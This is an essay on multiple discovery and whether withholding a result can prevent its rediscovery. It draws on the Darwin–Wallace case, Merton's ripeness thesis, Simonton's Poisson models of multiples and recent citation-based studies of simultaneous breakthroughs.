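# Independent rediscovery and the limits of suppressing knowledge

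## What multiple discovery is and why it matters for secrecy

Multiple discovery occurs when two or more people or teams independently make the same discovery or invention. It matters for secrecy because a result that one person withholds can still become public through someone who never saw it. The theory of natural selection is a well-known case. It explains how species change: individuals better suited to their conditions survive and breed more often, and over many generations their small differences add up. Two British naturalists arrived at this theory nineteen years apart, and the first published nothing about it during that time.

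### Darwin, Wallace and an unpublished theory

Wallace (1909), in *Acceptance Speech on Receiving the Darwin-Wallace Medal*, dated Charles Darwin's idea of natural selection to October 1838 and his own to February 1858, when he was collecting animals in what is now Indonesia. *Mind the gap* (van Wyhe, 2007) traces what Darwin did in the interval. He wrote a pencil sketch of the theory in 1842, expanded it into a 230-page essay in 1844, and kept gathering evidence alongside his other work. In April 1856 he explained the theory to the geologist Charles Lyell, who warned him that someone else might publish it first. Darwin began writing for publication the next month. He had finished more than ten chapters of a very large book when, in June 1858, he received a letter from Wallace enclosing an essay on the same theory. Wallace had thought out the theory in a few hours and posted the essay within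 the week.

In *To Charles Lyell*, a letter dated 18 June, Darwin admitted that the warning had come true. If Wallace had had the sketch of 1842, Darwin wrote, "he could not have made a better short abstract". Lyell and the botanist Joseph Hooker, who had read Darwin's essay of 1844, arranged for the two men's work to be presented together. Thirteen days after the letter, on 1 July, the Linnean Society of London, a naturalists' society, heard Wallace's essay and extracts from Darwin's unpublished writings. Hooker and Lyell wrote in *From J. D. Hooker and Charles Lyell to the Linnean Society* that the two men had conceived the theory "independently and unknown to one another".

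Until that day Darwin's theory was a withheld discovery, a result that its finder does not publish, whether by choice or under orders. Wallace's essay was an independent rediscovery because he reached the same result without seeing Darwin's theory or hearing that it existed. The rediscovery lag is the time from the first discovery of a result to the next independent one, which here was nineteen years and four months.

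Van Wyhe finds no clear evidence that Darwin withheld his theory for fear of how his colleagues, the Church or his wife would react, as many biographers have supposed. Darwin published ten books between 1839 and 1846, worked on barnacles until 1854, and had told friends all along that the book on species would have to wait its turn. About thirty relatives, friends and colleagues knew he believed that species change, and he paid the village schoolmaster £2 to copy out his 1844 essay, which suggests he was not afraid of others reading it. He did usually keep the mechanism, natural selection, to himself. Van Wyhe's case about Darwin's motive is persuasive, but the motive doesn't matter for rediscovery, because Wallace lacked the mechanism either way.

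Wallace and Darwin wrote to each other, which raises the question of how independent Wallace was. He knew from a letter of May 1857 that Darwin was preparing a work on species and varieties and had been collecting material for it for twenty years, but he did not know what it would argue. According to the editors' notes to the letter of 18 June in Darwin's correspondence, Wallace told a friend in January 1858 that Darwin might give him trouble "by arriving at another conclusion".

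Suspicion has mostly fallen on Darwin, whom some writers accuse of receiving Wallace's essay in early June or before and taking ideas from it. Smith (2016), in *Did Wallace's Ternate essay and letter on natural selection come as a reply ...*, argues against van Wyhe that Wallace very probably posted the essay in March, not April, so it could have arrived before 18 June. He still finds no solid evidence of theft. Darwin's priority for the main idea does not depend on when the essay arrived. A week after his first letter, Darwin reminded Lyell that his own 1844 essay, which Hooker had read "some dozen years ago", covered everything in Wallace's sketch more fully. Without dated papers and a witness like Hooker, it is hard to show that an unpublished discovery came first.

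### Multiples, singletons and the chance of being found again

*Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) used "multiples" for discoveries that people make independently more than once. The second discovery may come decades after the first. A singleton is a discovery that, as far as the record shows, only one person or team made.

Once a discovery is in print, other people have little reason to make it again, and those who were close to it usually stop. Wallace said that if Darwin had published after ten, fifteen or even eighteen years, "I should have had no part in it whatever". Natural selection would then be recorded as a singleton, although Wallace was on his way to it. So the fact that a discovery has only one known finder is weak evidence that nobody else could have made it. Unpublished discoveries are a better test, because other people still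 have reason to pursue them. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on Merton, gives the example of the chemist and physicist Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries were still unknown after his death and were made again by others.

The record is also biased in the opposite direction. If a discoverer never disclosed a finding and nobody has found it again, it appears on no list. Historians know the lag between Darwin and Wallace because Wallace reached the same theory. Secrets that have lasted have no such lag to measure, so an average over the known cases will make rediscovery look faster and more certain than it is.

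An enabling condition is an instrument, a material, a dataset, computing capacity or an earlier result that a discovery cannot be made without. Wallace listed what he and Darwin had in common, and some of it fits this description. Both had collected beetles in their youth, which trained them to notice small differences between similar species. Both had travelled in regions rich in animals and plants and seen how species are distributed over the earth. Both had also read Thomas Malthus on the checks that limit population. Malthus gave them the idea they still lacked, and Wallace compared the effect to friction on a match.

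Wallace added solitude, a passion for collecting and a speculative turn of mind, though these are better described as helpful than necessary. He thought the combination was rare enough to explain why Herbert Spencer and Thomas Huxley missed so simple an idea, and why three earlier writers who had stated the principle didn't see how it applied to the origin of species. His explanation is weak because he made it after the event from only two cases, himself and Darwin, and any two men have something in common. But part of it is hard to dismiss, since Malthus's book had been in print since 1798, forty years before Darwin read it. An enabling condition sets the earliest possible date for a discovery. How long the discovery then takes depends heavily on how many people meet the conditions and are looking at the problem.

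The hazard rate expresses that second part as a number. It is the chance, per unit of time, that someone repeats a discovery, given that nobody has repeated it yet. If that chance is one in ten each year, a secret has slightly less than an even chance of lasting seven years and about one chance in eight of lasting twenty.

Real hazards are seldom so steady. In 1844 Wallace had, by his own account, hardly thought of seriously studying nature, and he posed no threat to anyone's priority. By 1855 he had published a paper on how new species appear. Lyell read it and recommended it to Darwin, probably on the same visit when he gave his warning. Anyone who judged the risk in 1856 by the previous eighteen quiet years would have thought Darwin safe. Lyell, who was watching what other naturalists published, judged it better.

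### Rediscovery and reproduction

Wallace knew that Darwin was working on the problem of species, but not that Darwin had solved it. If he had known, his work would have been reproduction rather than rediscovery. Someone reproducing a discovery also has to work out the method, but knows that somebody else has already found one.

Knowing that a problem can be solved makes it easier to solve. Someone who knows this has less reason to divide his effort between that problem and others, and he can take a failure as a sign that he tried the wrong approach rather than a reason to give up. He will also find it easier to persuade an employer or a government to pay for another attempt. The same effect occurs in chess, where a player who is told that a position contains a forced win will often find it, but may miss the same win during a game without the hint. News of a success also tends to include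 details that narrow the search, such as who achieved it, with what equipment and in how many years.

Just the news that something can be done gives away most of the discovery if the hard part is believing it possible or thinking to try it. If the hard part is years of exact engineering, the news may free up funding without shortening the work very much.

Darwin made an announcement of this kind in a letter to Hooker early in their correspondence. He wrote that he thought he had found "the simple way by which species become exquisitely adapted to various ends" (quoted by van Wyhe), but did not say what it was. If Wallace had read that sentence and believed it, his 1858 essay would count as a reproduction.

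Anyone who withholds a discovery must therefore hide both how it works and that it exists. Organisations often guard the method but advertise its existence to impress customers or frighten enemies, which makes rediscovery easier because others then know it is possible. So the lag in a case like Darwin's, where the news did not get out, is a poor guide to how long a method will stay private once its owner has shown what it can do.

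A person who steals a result, or hears it from a colleague, has copied it rather than rediscovered or reproduced it. Better security can prevent this kind of leak, but it can't stop people who never had access to the secret from discovering it independently.

### Prevention and delay

Withholding a discovery prevents it from spreading if nobody else makes it while it still matters. If others do make it in that time, but later than they would have learned it from a publication, withholding only delays the spread. Whether a given lag amounts to prevention or delay therefore depends on how long the discovery matters. A software flaw matters until its maker has repaired it and users have installed the repair, so a two-year lag may be enough to prevent the spread. A method of making a poison matters indefinitely, so even a twenty-year lag is only a delay.

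Delay can still be useful if somebody uses the time. In his autobiography, as van Wyhe quotes it, Darwin wrote that he "gained much by my delay in publishing" and lost nothing by it. His book was far stronger as a result. The holder of a dangerous result might use the years to prepare a defence against it. But delay also holds back other people, who cannot build on what they have not seen. Lyell and Hooker made this point in the letter introducing Darwin and Wallace's *On the Tendency of Species to form Varieties*. They approved of printing Wallace's essay only if Darwin did not withhold his own, and argued that it would serve "the interests of science generally" for others to have the theory at once as a starting point.

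Whether withholding a discovery will prevent others from making it, delay them or have no effect depends partly on whether anyone else would make it, who they would be and how soon they would do it. Wallace believed that he and Darwin were the only people of their time able to arrive at the theory of natural selection. If he was right, the theory might have waited a good deal longer without him. Darwin's rediscoverer was Wallace, an admirer on the far side of the world who wrote to him first, but a weapons laboratory has to consider less friendly ones. Withholding is safer when only a few friendly institutions are equipped to make the discovery than when any competent student could. How soon rediscovery comes depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance of it happening in a given period if it hasn't happened already, and on whether that rate is rising.

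The last question, whether the finder would publish, is easy to overlook. Wallace sent his essay only to Darwin, asking him to pass it to Lyell if he thought well enough of it, and did not ask for it to be published. For thirteen days, Darwin and his two friends could decide what to do with it. If a second finder also keeps quiet, the public learns nothing, and the two finders may never learn of each other. Public-key cryptography, a way of exchanging secret messages without first sharing a key, was first discovered inside a British government agency and kept secret. It became public because the researchers who rediscovered it chose to publish. But a second finder's silence is not reassuring when the fear is that the knowledge will be used, because a hostile government that rediscovers a weapon has good reason to keep it secret.

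People who have studied multiple discoveries, or "multiples", disagree about whether they show that discoveries are inevitable. According to the ripeness thesis, which Merton defended, a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators work on the problem, so hiding it can only gain time. A rival view holds that chance would produce multiples whenever many people try many things, so even a long list of them doesn't prove that any particular discovery was bound to happen. Wallace called his own share in discovering natural selection "a singular piece of good luck". Other critics doubt the lists because they think many supposed multiples are different discoveries that later writers grouped under one name. People who have to decide what to do with a result also disagree about withholding it. Some think it is futile, others think it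 gains useful time, and still others think it can prevent a discovery from spreading when few people are able to make it or have any reason to look.

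## The view that discoveries come when their time is ripe

The ripeness thesis holds that the date of a discovery depends much less on the discoverer's gifts than on what a society already knows and what problems it cares about. If so, a person who withholds a result is only one of several people who could have produced it. Merton credited the thesis's standing in sociology to a 1917 essay by the American anthropologist A. L. Kroeber and to a list of discoveries made independently by more than one person, which the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published in 1922. The idea is older than either work. Merton found it in Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein, among others, and thought that this history confirmed the thesis, since people kept arriving at it independently.

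### A growing stock of knowledge and a steady supply of talent

Kroeber accepted that some people are far abler than others and that they inherit much of their ability, but he denied that ability explains when discoveries happen. The share of gifted people in any large population stays roughly the same from one generation to the next, while the number and kind of discoveries change enormously. Kroeber therefore looked for the cause of these changes in the civilisation around the gifted person. He wrote that a hundred Aristotles among the cave dwellers would have done less for science than "a dozen plodding mediocrities in the twentieth century".

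Natural selection was one of Kroeber's main examples. He argued that if Darwin had lived fifty years later, Wallace would have reached the idea first. If Darwin had lived fifty years earlier, he would have missed the idea, as the French evolutionist Lamarck did, or dropped it, or published it and been ignored. Kroeber also inferred from Wallace's closeness to Darwin that others were close behind them both, and would have done the work "immediately, as history reckons time" if the two men had died. But one rediscoverer is weak evidence of many more, and Wallace himself thought there were not many. A historian may also count ten years as immediate, which is a long time for someone guarding the design of a weapon.

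Kroeber made his boldest claim about Gregor Mendel, whose experiments with plants revealed the basic rules of heredity. Mendel published in 1865, and biologists ignored him. In 1900 three botanists arrived at the same rules within a few weeks. Kroeber wrote that without those three, six others would have announced the rules within another year. He dated the discovery to 1900 and said it "infallibly must have been discovered then".

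Mendel had the result in 1865, thirty-five years before its time was supposedly ripe, which is a problem for the thesis. Kroeber could set that date aside only by counting a discovery from when other scientists take it up. Anyone interested in secrecy has to count from when somebody first has the result, because that person can already use it. Mendel's paper was in print but had about as much effect as a secret, and the rediscovery lag was thirty-five years.

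Ogburn and Thomas supported the argument with a list, drawn from histories of science and technology, of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Four observers found sunspots in 1611, for example, and both Newton and Leibniz invented calculus. Ogburn explained the reasoning behind the list in a book published the same year. Ability in any population follows a bell curve, inventors come from its upper part, and the curve probably changes little over the centuries. The stock of tools, materials and techniques, however, grows because people seldom lose useful knowledge, and each addition gives later inventors more to combine. The inventors of the telegraph already had electricity, coils, batteries and circuits, and their main achievement was to put them together. Even very talented people could not have built a street car in the last ice age, because the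 parts did not exist. But because talented people are always at hand, somebody is likely to combine the parts once they do exist.

Ogburn was more cautious about inevitability than his reputation suggests. "That some inventions are inevitable seems probable", he wrote, and gave the steamboat as an example, since boats and steam engines already existed. He was less sure about the wheel, which people seem to have invented only once. Rolling logs and draught animals can hardly have been enough to make it inevitable. He thought that a fuller account of the conditions would explain such cases, and that "chance" is a name for the conditions nobody has identified. This is a sensible attitude to research, but it makes the thesis hard to refute, because a defender can always blame a late or missing invention on a condition nobody has noticed yet.

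Other anthropologists thought that Kroeber had left too little to the individual. Savage Minds' *Responses to the superorganic* (2013) recounts Alexander Goldenweiser's 1917 argument that innovators inevitably put something of their own into what they add to a civilisation. He was surely right about philosophies and works of art, which nobody else would have produced in the same form. His point matters less where people care only about what a result does, since a poison would be just as deadly if a second chemist reached it by his own route.

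### Merton on discoveries with only one finder

In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, Merton (1961) used a larger collection of 264 multiples, to which later researchers have fitted statistical models. No collection of multiples, however large, can show how many discoveries had a single finder. Merton dealt with this by reversing the usual view that a discovery with one finder is normal and a multiple is a curious coincidence. He called singletons "the residual cases, requiring special explanation" and proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", as quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*.

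Merton's argument starts from the fact that scientists who have no contact with each other often reach the same result. He took this as a sign that they respond to the same social and intellectual forces. Practical needs and developments within a science lead many people to the same problem, and they draw on the same stock of knowledge to solve it. Once the first result is published, the others stop, as Wallace would have, and the record shows only one discoverer. This is called a forestalled multiple. If most singletons, the discoveries credited to one person, are of this kind, a long list of them is no evidence against the thesis.

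On its own, that last step would make the thesis impossible to refute, since multiples would support it and singletons would not count against it. Merton therefore needed evidence that the other discoverers existed. He pointed first to scientists who sometimes abandon well-advanced work because a rival's paper has just reported the answer. Others publish anyway and add a note acknowledging the earlier discovery.

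He also pointed to how scientists race one another and try to avoid being beaten. In a survey of eminent American scientists, rivalry ranked just below personal curiosity as a motive for their work. Many keep their early work secret for fear of being overtaken, then publish prematurely to establish a claim. In 1828, followers of the French social theorist Saint-Simon were already complaining that this fear made scientists work secretly and hastily. By the 1950s the United States had a Bio-Sciences Information Exchange, intended partly to spare researchers the distress of finding, with a manuscript ready to send, that somebody else had already done the work.

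Abandoned work is the best of this evidence, because a historian can read the notes and judge how far the person had got. The races and precautions show only what scientists feared, and a scientist may hurry to beat a rival who would have failed. All of this evidence also comes from problems that several people were known to be pursuing. We can learn little from it about problems that only one person had thought to work on, which are the ones where a secret is safest.

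Merton thought the thesis left room for genius, even though a discovery that others would have made anyway doesn't depend on an exceptional mind. He argued that if a genius's discoveries stayed unknown, other people would eventually make them, but no single person would make them all. A genius therefore does the work of a considerable number of less gifted people. His evidence was that great scientists take part in a great many multiples. In his 1961 paper, he reported at least 32 involving the physicist Lord Kelvin.

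On Merton's account, if a genius kept all his results secret, different scientists would rediscover them at different times. Some results might take a very long time, because "eventually" sets no limit. The account also makes it true by definition that others would rediscover a genius's results, when only evidence can show whether they would. A scientist whose best result nobody would ever have found again does not fit Merton's description of a genius, though most people would say that such a scientist had the strongest claim to be called one.

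### Patent law and the sole inventor

Patent law rewards inventions that would not have been obvious to other people in the field, so lawyers care whether others were about to make them. Lemley (2011) reviewed the histories of famous inventions in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* and concluded that the lone inventor is largely a myth. Alexander Graham Bell applied for his telephone patent on the same day as an independent inventor, Elisha Gray. Sawyer and Man developed an electric lamp, and Thomas Edison found a better filament for it. At least eight people worked on steamboats in early America, where different states gave patents to different claimants. Robert Fulton became famous as the inventor because he obtained a broad patent, decades after some of the others.

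Lemley gives several reasons why different inventors arrive at the same invention. A new demand appears and many firms try to meet it. A component suddenly becomes cheaper or better, as when improved batteries make portable versions of a device practical. Most inventions are small steps from earlier ones, so anyone who has followed the earlier steps can take the next. Finally, the laws of physics allow only a few designs to work, so people who start with different designs end up with similar ones.

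According to Lemley, true singletons often come from an accident or a mistake in an experiment. Someone who keeps a result secret therefore has better reason to expect a long lead if it came about that way than if it was the next step in a well-known line of work.

Lemley's broader claim, that two or more teams independently produce almost all significant inventions at about the same time, has weaker support. He credits Ogburn and Thomas with finding that sole invention is rare, but they listed only inventions made more than once. Ogburn wrote that one could no doubt compile a striking list of inventions made only once. Lemley also cites research which found that between 90 and 98 per cent of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors rather than copiers. Unlike the list, these figures are shares of a total, but that total leaves out every invention that nobody else made, because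 a patent holder sues only when somebody else is using the same invention.

When one party blocks a method, others may find a better one. James Watt's steam engine patent covered the basic idea so broadly that rivals looked for designs outside it, and according to Lemley, one of those designs finally made steam engines practical. The rivals knew what Watt had built and that it worked, so secrecy would not have pushed them to look for alternatives in the same way. His case is closer to that of an organisation that demonstrates a capability but refuses to share the method, which gives others a reason to develop their own.

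### The technological completion conjecture

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more general claim, which he called the technological completion conjecture. According to the conjecture, if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture concerns capabilities, such as flight or the power to destroy a city, rather than particular inventions, so it could be true even if nobody ever built the same machine twice.

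The conjecture applies only if development continues. Development does not stop when one laboratory withholds a result, or when one country bans a line of research while others pursue it. Stopping it would take something close to a general and lasting halt. If the conjecture is true and development continues, withholding a capability can only delay it.

But the conjecture has no time limit. Even a secret that lasted two hundred years would be consistent with it, so no experience of keeping secrets could show it to be false. It is also of little use to someone who needs a result to stay private for ten years, because that person needs to know how likely rediscovery is within that time.

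### From "found twice" to "bound to happen"

All these versions of the thesis move from the fact that people often make the same discovery twice to the claim that somebody was bound to make it. A common complaint about the evidence for repeated discovery is that the lists are selective, because anyone who sets out to collect multiples will find some and has no reason to record discoveries made only once.

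Merton answered that the record omits multiples much more readily than singletons, because people who stop work when a rival publishes usually leave no trace in the histories. He also argued that scientists and their biographers play down priority, because a scientist is supposed to be both original and modest about it. As a rule of thumb, he suggested that a biographer who says a scientist cared nothing for priority will probably describe a quarrel over it some pages later. For example, one book Merton cites quotes the surgeon Harvey Cushing describing his fellow American William Halsted as indifferent to such matters. About twenty pages later, it prints a letter in which Halsted claims to have anticipated another doctor's work by five or six years.

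This is a good answer to the complaint that list-makers have exaggerated the number of multiples. There are probably more than anyone has listed, and surveys of working scientists have since tried to measure how many. But it does not show that discoveries are inevitable, because that also depends on the problems people tried and failed to solve, and failed attempts leave even less trace than forestalled ones.

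Suppose two teams work on each of a hundred problems, and each team has a one-in-five chance of success, independent of the other's. On average, both teams will solve four of the problems, only one team will solve thirty-two, and sixty-four will remain unsolved. A historian who collects multiples will find the four and may well conclude that their time had come, even though each had a 64 percent chance of remaining unsolved.

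If twenty such teams work on each problem, they will solve about ninety-nine of the hundred, and it is fair to call those discoveries "inevitable". Withholding then achieves very little, because if one team hides its answer, the other nineteen still have nearly a 99 per cent chance of finding it between them. With only two teams, the chance that the other one finds it is one in five. Real teams are less independent than these. If all twenty learned the same methods and share the same mistaken assumption, they may be little more likely to succeed than a single team.

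The thesis depends on how many competent people were working on a problem, how often such work fails, and how long they had, none of which a list of multiple discoveries records. Merton wrote in 1963 that discoveries are inevitable only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions", and that nobody knows how many scientists of what ability it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. He was worried about governments that wanted to save money by supporting one team per problem, and warned that if they cut the number of investigators far enough, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time.

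Merton meant this as advice on how to get discoveries made, but someone who wants to prevent one can use it too. Hiding a result does not by itself stop others who are working on the problem. It is more effective when they are few, or when the secrecy also denies them the earlier results, instruments or computing power they would need. Lemley cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr for the similar point that where knowledge of the world is scarce and closely guarded, few people can invent anything and simultaneous inventions are rare. The same scarcity holds back harmless inventions, so a society that relied on it to keep its secrets would lose much of its other progress.

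## The view that multiples are what chance would produce

If enough people try enough problems, some problems will by chance be solved by more than one person, even when no discovery is inevitable. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested that a standard formula for rare events, the Poisson distribution, describes how often this happens. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested this suggestion from 1978 onwards. In *Abstracts 1-199*, his summaries of his own papers, Simonton writes that sociologists had taken multiples as proof that progress in science and technology is inevitable, but he thought that chance explained them better.

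### How many finders to expect

If a hundred people work separately on a problem, and each has a one in a hundred chance of solving it, on average one will succeed. The chance that all of them fail is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. The chance that exactly one succeeds is also about 37 per cent, since any of the hundred could be the one who succeeds while the other ninety-nine fail. The remaining 26 per cent or so is the chance that two or more succeed.

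The size of the group hardly matters. A thousand people with one chance in a thousand each would give almost the same figures, because the average number of finders per problem is still one. If μ stands for that average, then for a large group with small individual chances the probability of exactly k finders is very close to

e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is k multiplied by every smaller whole number down to one, so 3! is 6. The formula is the Poisson distribution, and it divides by k! because the order of the finders does not matter. When the mean is 1, 37 per cent of problems have no finder, 37 per cent have one, 18 per cent have two, 6 per cent have three and 2 per cent have four or more.

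A historian looking back on a thousand such problems would find about 264 multiples, which happens to be the size of Merton's collection. About eighty of these would have three or more finders and would make an impressive list. But all thousand problems were equally hard, and about 368 of them would have gone unsolved.

Those 368 are nulltons, discoveries that people could have made in a given period but nobody did. The dispute over inevitability is largely about how many nulltons there are. The ripeness thesis implies almost none once the prerequisites exist, whereas a mean of 1 implies that more than a third of the possible discoveries go unmade.

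The formula also gives a rough answer to a question that Merton raised but did not solve, which is how much duplicated effort is enough that further investigators would barely improve the odds. The share of problems solved is 86 per cent with a mean of 2, 95 per cent with a mean of 3, and 99 per cent with a mean of about 4.6. A discovery is therefore "inevitable" in the everyday sense only if, on average, four or five people would have made it had none of them stopped early.

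The chance that someone else finds a secret result depends on whether the person keeping it knows he was first. With a mean of 1 finder per problem, multiples make up 26 of every 63 solved problems, so the first finder of a result has a 42 per cent chance that somebody else will follow. For a finder who doesn't know whether he is first, the chance that someone else has found the result or will find it is 63 per cent. This figure is higher because each multiple has at least two finders, so multiples account for a larger share of finders than of solved problems. Both figures assume that the others carry on working, as they would if they heard nothing.

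### Merton's collection as a test

A collection of multiples leaves out singletons and nulltons, so the mean has to be inferred from how many multiples there are of each size. Under the Poisson formula, the ratio of triplets (discoveries with three finders) to doublets (two finders) is a third of the mean.

The breakdown usually quoted for Merton's 264 cases is 179 doublets, 51 triplets, 17 quadruplets, 6 quintuplets and 8 sextuplets. The remaining three presumably had more than six finders. Dividing 51 by 179 and multiplying by three gives a mean of about 0.85, which determines the rest of the distribution.

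| Finders | Merton's cases | Chance model, mean 0.85 | If somebody solves every problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not recorded | 490 | 0 |
| 1 | not recorded | 419 | 314 |
| 2 | 179 | 179 | 179 |
| 3 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| 4 | 17 | 11 | 10 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 8 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |

The chance model matches the doublets and triplets because its mean was fitted to them. The larger multiples are the real test, and the model predicts too few of them: 11 quadruplets where 17 were recorded, 2 quintuplets where 6 were, and about a quarter of a sextuplet where 8 were. It still accounts for more than 99 per cent of the variation among the five recorded counts, because doublets and triplets make up most of the collection. This explains how Simonton could report in 1978 that the Poisson distribution predicted almost all the variation in the collections of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas,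 while later researchers rejected it using the same kind of data.

Simonton concluded that historians had probably missed a great many multiples, especially those with few finders, and that complete failure was common enough to make the course of science and technology "to a large measure indeterminate". He thought luck played so large a part that the theory of great geniuses was no more tenable than the theory of social inevitability. A year later he compared chance, genius and the "zeitgeist" (the intellectual climate of a period) as explanations of 579 multiples, using data on 789 scientists and inventors. He looked at how the number of finders varied, overall and within each discipline, and at whether eminent people took part in more multiples or reached them first. Chance explained the multiples best and the zeitgeist second best, and he combined features of all three in one probabilistic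 account.

This view weakens Merton's argument from the multiples of great scientists. A scientist who makes many attempts will have many successes, and some of them will coincide with other people's by chance. Kelvin's 32 multiples are roughly what we would expect from a very productive scientist, whether or not each discovery was inevitable.

The weak point in Simonton's case is the 490 nulltons, which nobody has observed. That count comes from extending a curve backwards from discoveries that two or more people made to discoveries that nobody made, and a different assumption about the process would give a different count.

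The last column of the table is for a model in which somebody solves every problem and publishes the answer, and on average 0.57 other people finish independently before the news reaches them. Everyone else gives up, as in Merton's forestalled multiples. The predictions for discoveries with two or more finders are almost identical to those of the chance model, but there are no nulltons. Merton's collection therefore cannot show whether people missed many discoveries or none.

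The mean of 0.85 comes from a world in which most finders announced their results. If publication keeps the number of finders low, that figure may seriously understate how many people would have found a secret result.

### Simonton's variants and a rival model

Simonton examined the assumptions himself in 1986 with six Monte Carlo simulations, which use random numbers to imitate a process many times over. All six started from the same basic chance mechanism. He then added complications: possibilities that run out as work proceeds, communication of successes and failures, and problems with unequal chances of success. The simulations produced the same distribution of finders per multiple but different numbers of nulltons, the discoveries that nobody makes.

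The disagreement is not surprising, because scientists who hear that a problem has been solved can turn to another, which spreads their effort and may leave fewer problems unsolved, while news of failures could have the opposite effect by discouraging people from trying a problem that one more attempt would have solved. Simonton still concluded that the underlying process was chance. But his claim about indeterminate progress depends on a particular figure for nulltons, and his simulations don't support any.

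The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner had proposed a rival model in 1983. According to Simonton, they argued that a "negative contagious Poisson" explained the record better. In this model each discovery lowers the chance of the next one, as would happen if news of a success led others to stop, so large multiples are rarer than under the simple formula. Brannigan and Wanner took this as support for a zeitgeist theory in which communication between scientists is central.

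Simonton replied that the simple Poisson model is the contagious model with contagion set to zero, and that the data showed contagion to be very near zero. His estimates from three collections (his own, Merton's, and Ogburn and Thomas's) were all small and positive, whereas Brannigan and Wanner's theory predicts a negative effect. He added that both models make singletons more common than multiples and put the probability of a nullton above one third, so even Brannigan and Wanner's model leaves a large part to chance.

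Simonton seems to have the stronger argument about the direction of the effect, and Merton's surplus of sextuplets supports him. But news of a discovery may still have an effect. If some problems attract a much larger number of able people than others, large multiples will be more common than the simple formula predicts, and the counts will look like positive contagion even though no discovery made another more likely. This could easily hide a real tendency for scientists to stop when they hear of a success. Simonton himself argued that the finders of a multiple often succeed at about the same time because there are few rediscoveries once the news is out.

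### The disruption index and the long tail

All these arguments rest on a few hundred cases that historians picked by hand. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) instead looked for multiples in citation data, using a measure called the disruption index. For a given paper, the index sorts later papers into three groups: those that cite the paper but none of its references, those that cite both, and those that cite only the references. The index is the number of papers in the first group minus the number in the second, divided by the total in all three.

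Suppose eighty later papers cite only the new paper, twenty cite it together with its references, and a hundred cite only the references. The index is then (80 − 20) / 200, or 0.3. It runs from 1, when all the later papers cite only the new paper, to −1, when they all cite it together with its references.

Li and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that a paper has displaced its most-cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles. They found that this reference typically receives about 40 per cent of all citations to a paper's references, so it is the new paper's main competitor. If several papers displace the same reference, Li and colleagues count them as versions of one discovery.

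They tested this interpretation on more than 40 million journal articles. Among the 2 per cent with the highest scores, 62 per cent shared a field with their most-cited reference. If papers took their fields at random from the 292 available, the figure would be 1.5 per cent. Li and colleagues also examined the ten most recommended papers from an earlier survey in which twenty scientists had nominated breakthroughs. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the double helix of DNA, for instance, displaced one by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey that had proposed a triple helix.

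They then selected 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 that had at least a hundred citations and a score above 0.2, and grouped those with the same most-cited reference. The number of papers per group had a long tail and did not follow a Poisson distribution. Very large groups were rare but much more common than that distribution predicts.

To check that the index had not created this pattern, Li and colleagues compared four datasets:

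- Merton's 264 multiples, from 1600 to 1950;
- Simonton's enlarged collection of 1,434, from 1350 to 1990, which took him a decade of searching by hand;
- 880 cases from the Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures, where a similarity score above 50 per cent marked a multiple (1999 to 2017);
- 624 multiple breakthroughs from 1900 to 2020, which a large language model identified in the Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of publications.

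All four had the long tail, and a power law fitted them better than a Poisson distribution. In a power law, each doubling of the number of finders divides the number of cases by the same factor. The number of cases therefore falls much more slowly than in a Poisson distribution, where each extra finder divides it by a larger factor than the one before.

Li and colleagues attribute the Poisson model to Merton, although Price introduced it and Simonton used it to argue against Merton's view that discoveries are inevitable. They think the long tail contradicts the model but supports Merton's main claim. They conclude that breakthroughs are rare but "inevitable under the right intellectual conditions".

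### Whether papers that displace the same reference made the same discovery

There is little evidence that such papers report the same discovery. Sharing a field is a very weak test when the fields are as broad as molecular biology, and scientists mostly cite work in their own field. The useful comparison would be with how often ordinary papers share a field with their most-cited references, rather than with fields chosen at random.

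Li and colleagues also reason that if each of two papers is functionally equivalent to the reference it displaced, the two must be equivalent to each other. Functional equivalence usually means that two results serve the same purpose despite a difference in form. Watson and Crick's paper addressed the same question as Pauling and Corey's, but its model of DNA replaced theirs because it was right and theirs was wrong. A chemist who had only Pauling and Corey's triple helix did not know the structure of DNA.

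Sharing a reference also does not show that two papers were independent. The second might have appeared twenty years later, written by people who had read the first carefully. Li and colleagues say, for example, that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed the double helix independently in 1953, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray results before they completed their model. A figure caption in Li and colleagues' paper describes multiple discoveries as "not independent", though they may mean only that one finder makes another statistically more likely. But if the papers influenced each other, they cannot show that anyone would have made the discovery alone.

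The index also misses genuine multiples. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) point out in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* that when one twin paper cites the other, later authors who cite both count as citing a paper together with its reference. In the extreme case, that single citation changes the index from 1 to −1, and a paper with that score would not enter Li and colleagues' sample.

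Kim and colleagues built an alternative measure that uses the wider citation network to compare the work that came before a paper with the work that came after it. The ten papers on which it disagreed most with the disruption index all belonged to simultaneous breakthroughs, made either by separate teams or by the same authors in two publications. After controlling for the number of citations, they found that their measure significantly helped identify 302 papers that had won Nobel Prizes, while the disruption index did not. A sample based on the index therefore probably includes many papers that merely build on the same earlier work and misses many true simultaneous discoveries.

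### Whether inevitability follows

The long tail itself is better supported, because three of the four datasets did not come from the disruption index. Merton's eight sextuplets alone cast doubt on the simple formula. Historians' choices may explain part of the tail, since a discovery with six claimants makes a better story than one with two, and Simonton thought the missing multiples were mostly small ones. The protein data do not depend on historians' choices, but 50 per cent similarity is a loose standard for calling two results the same.

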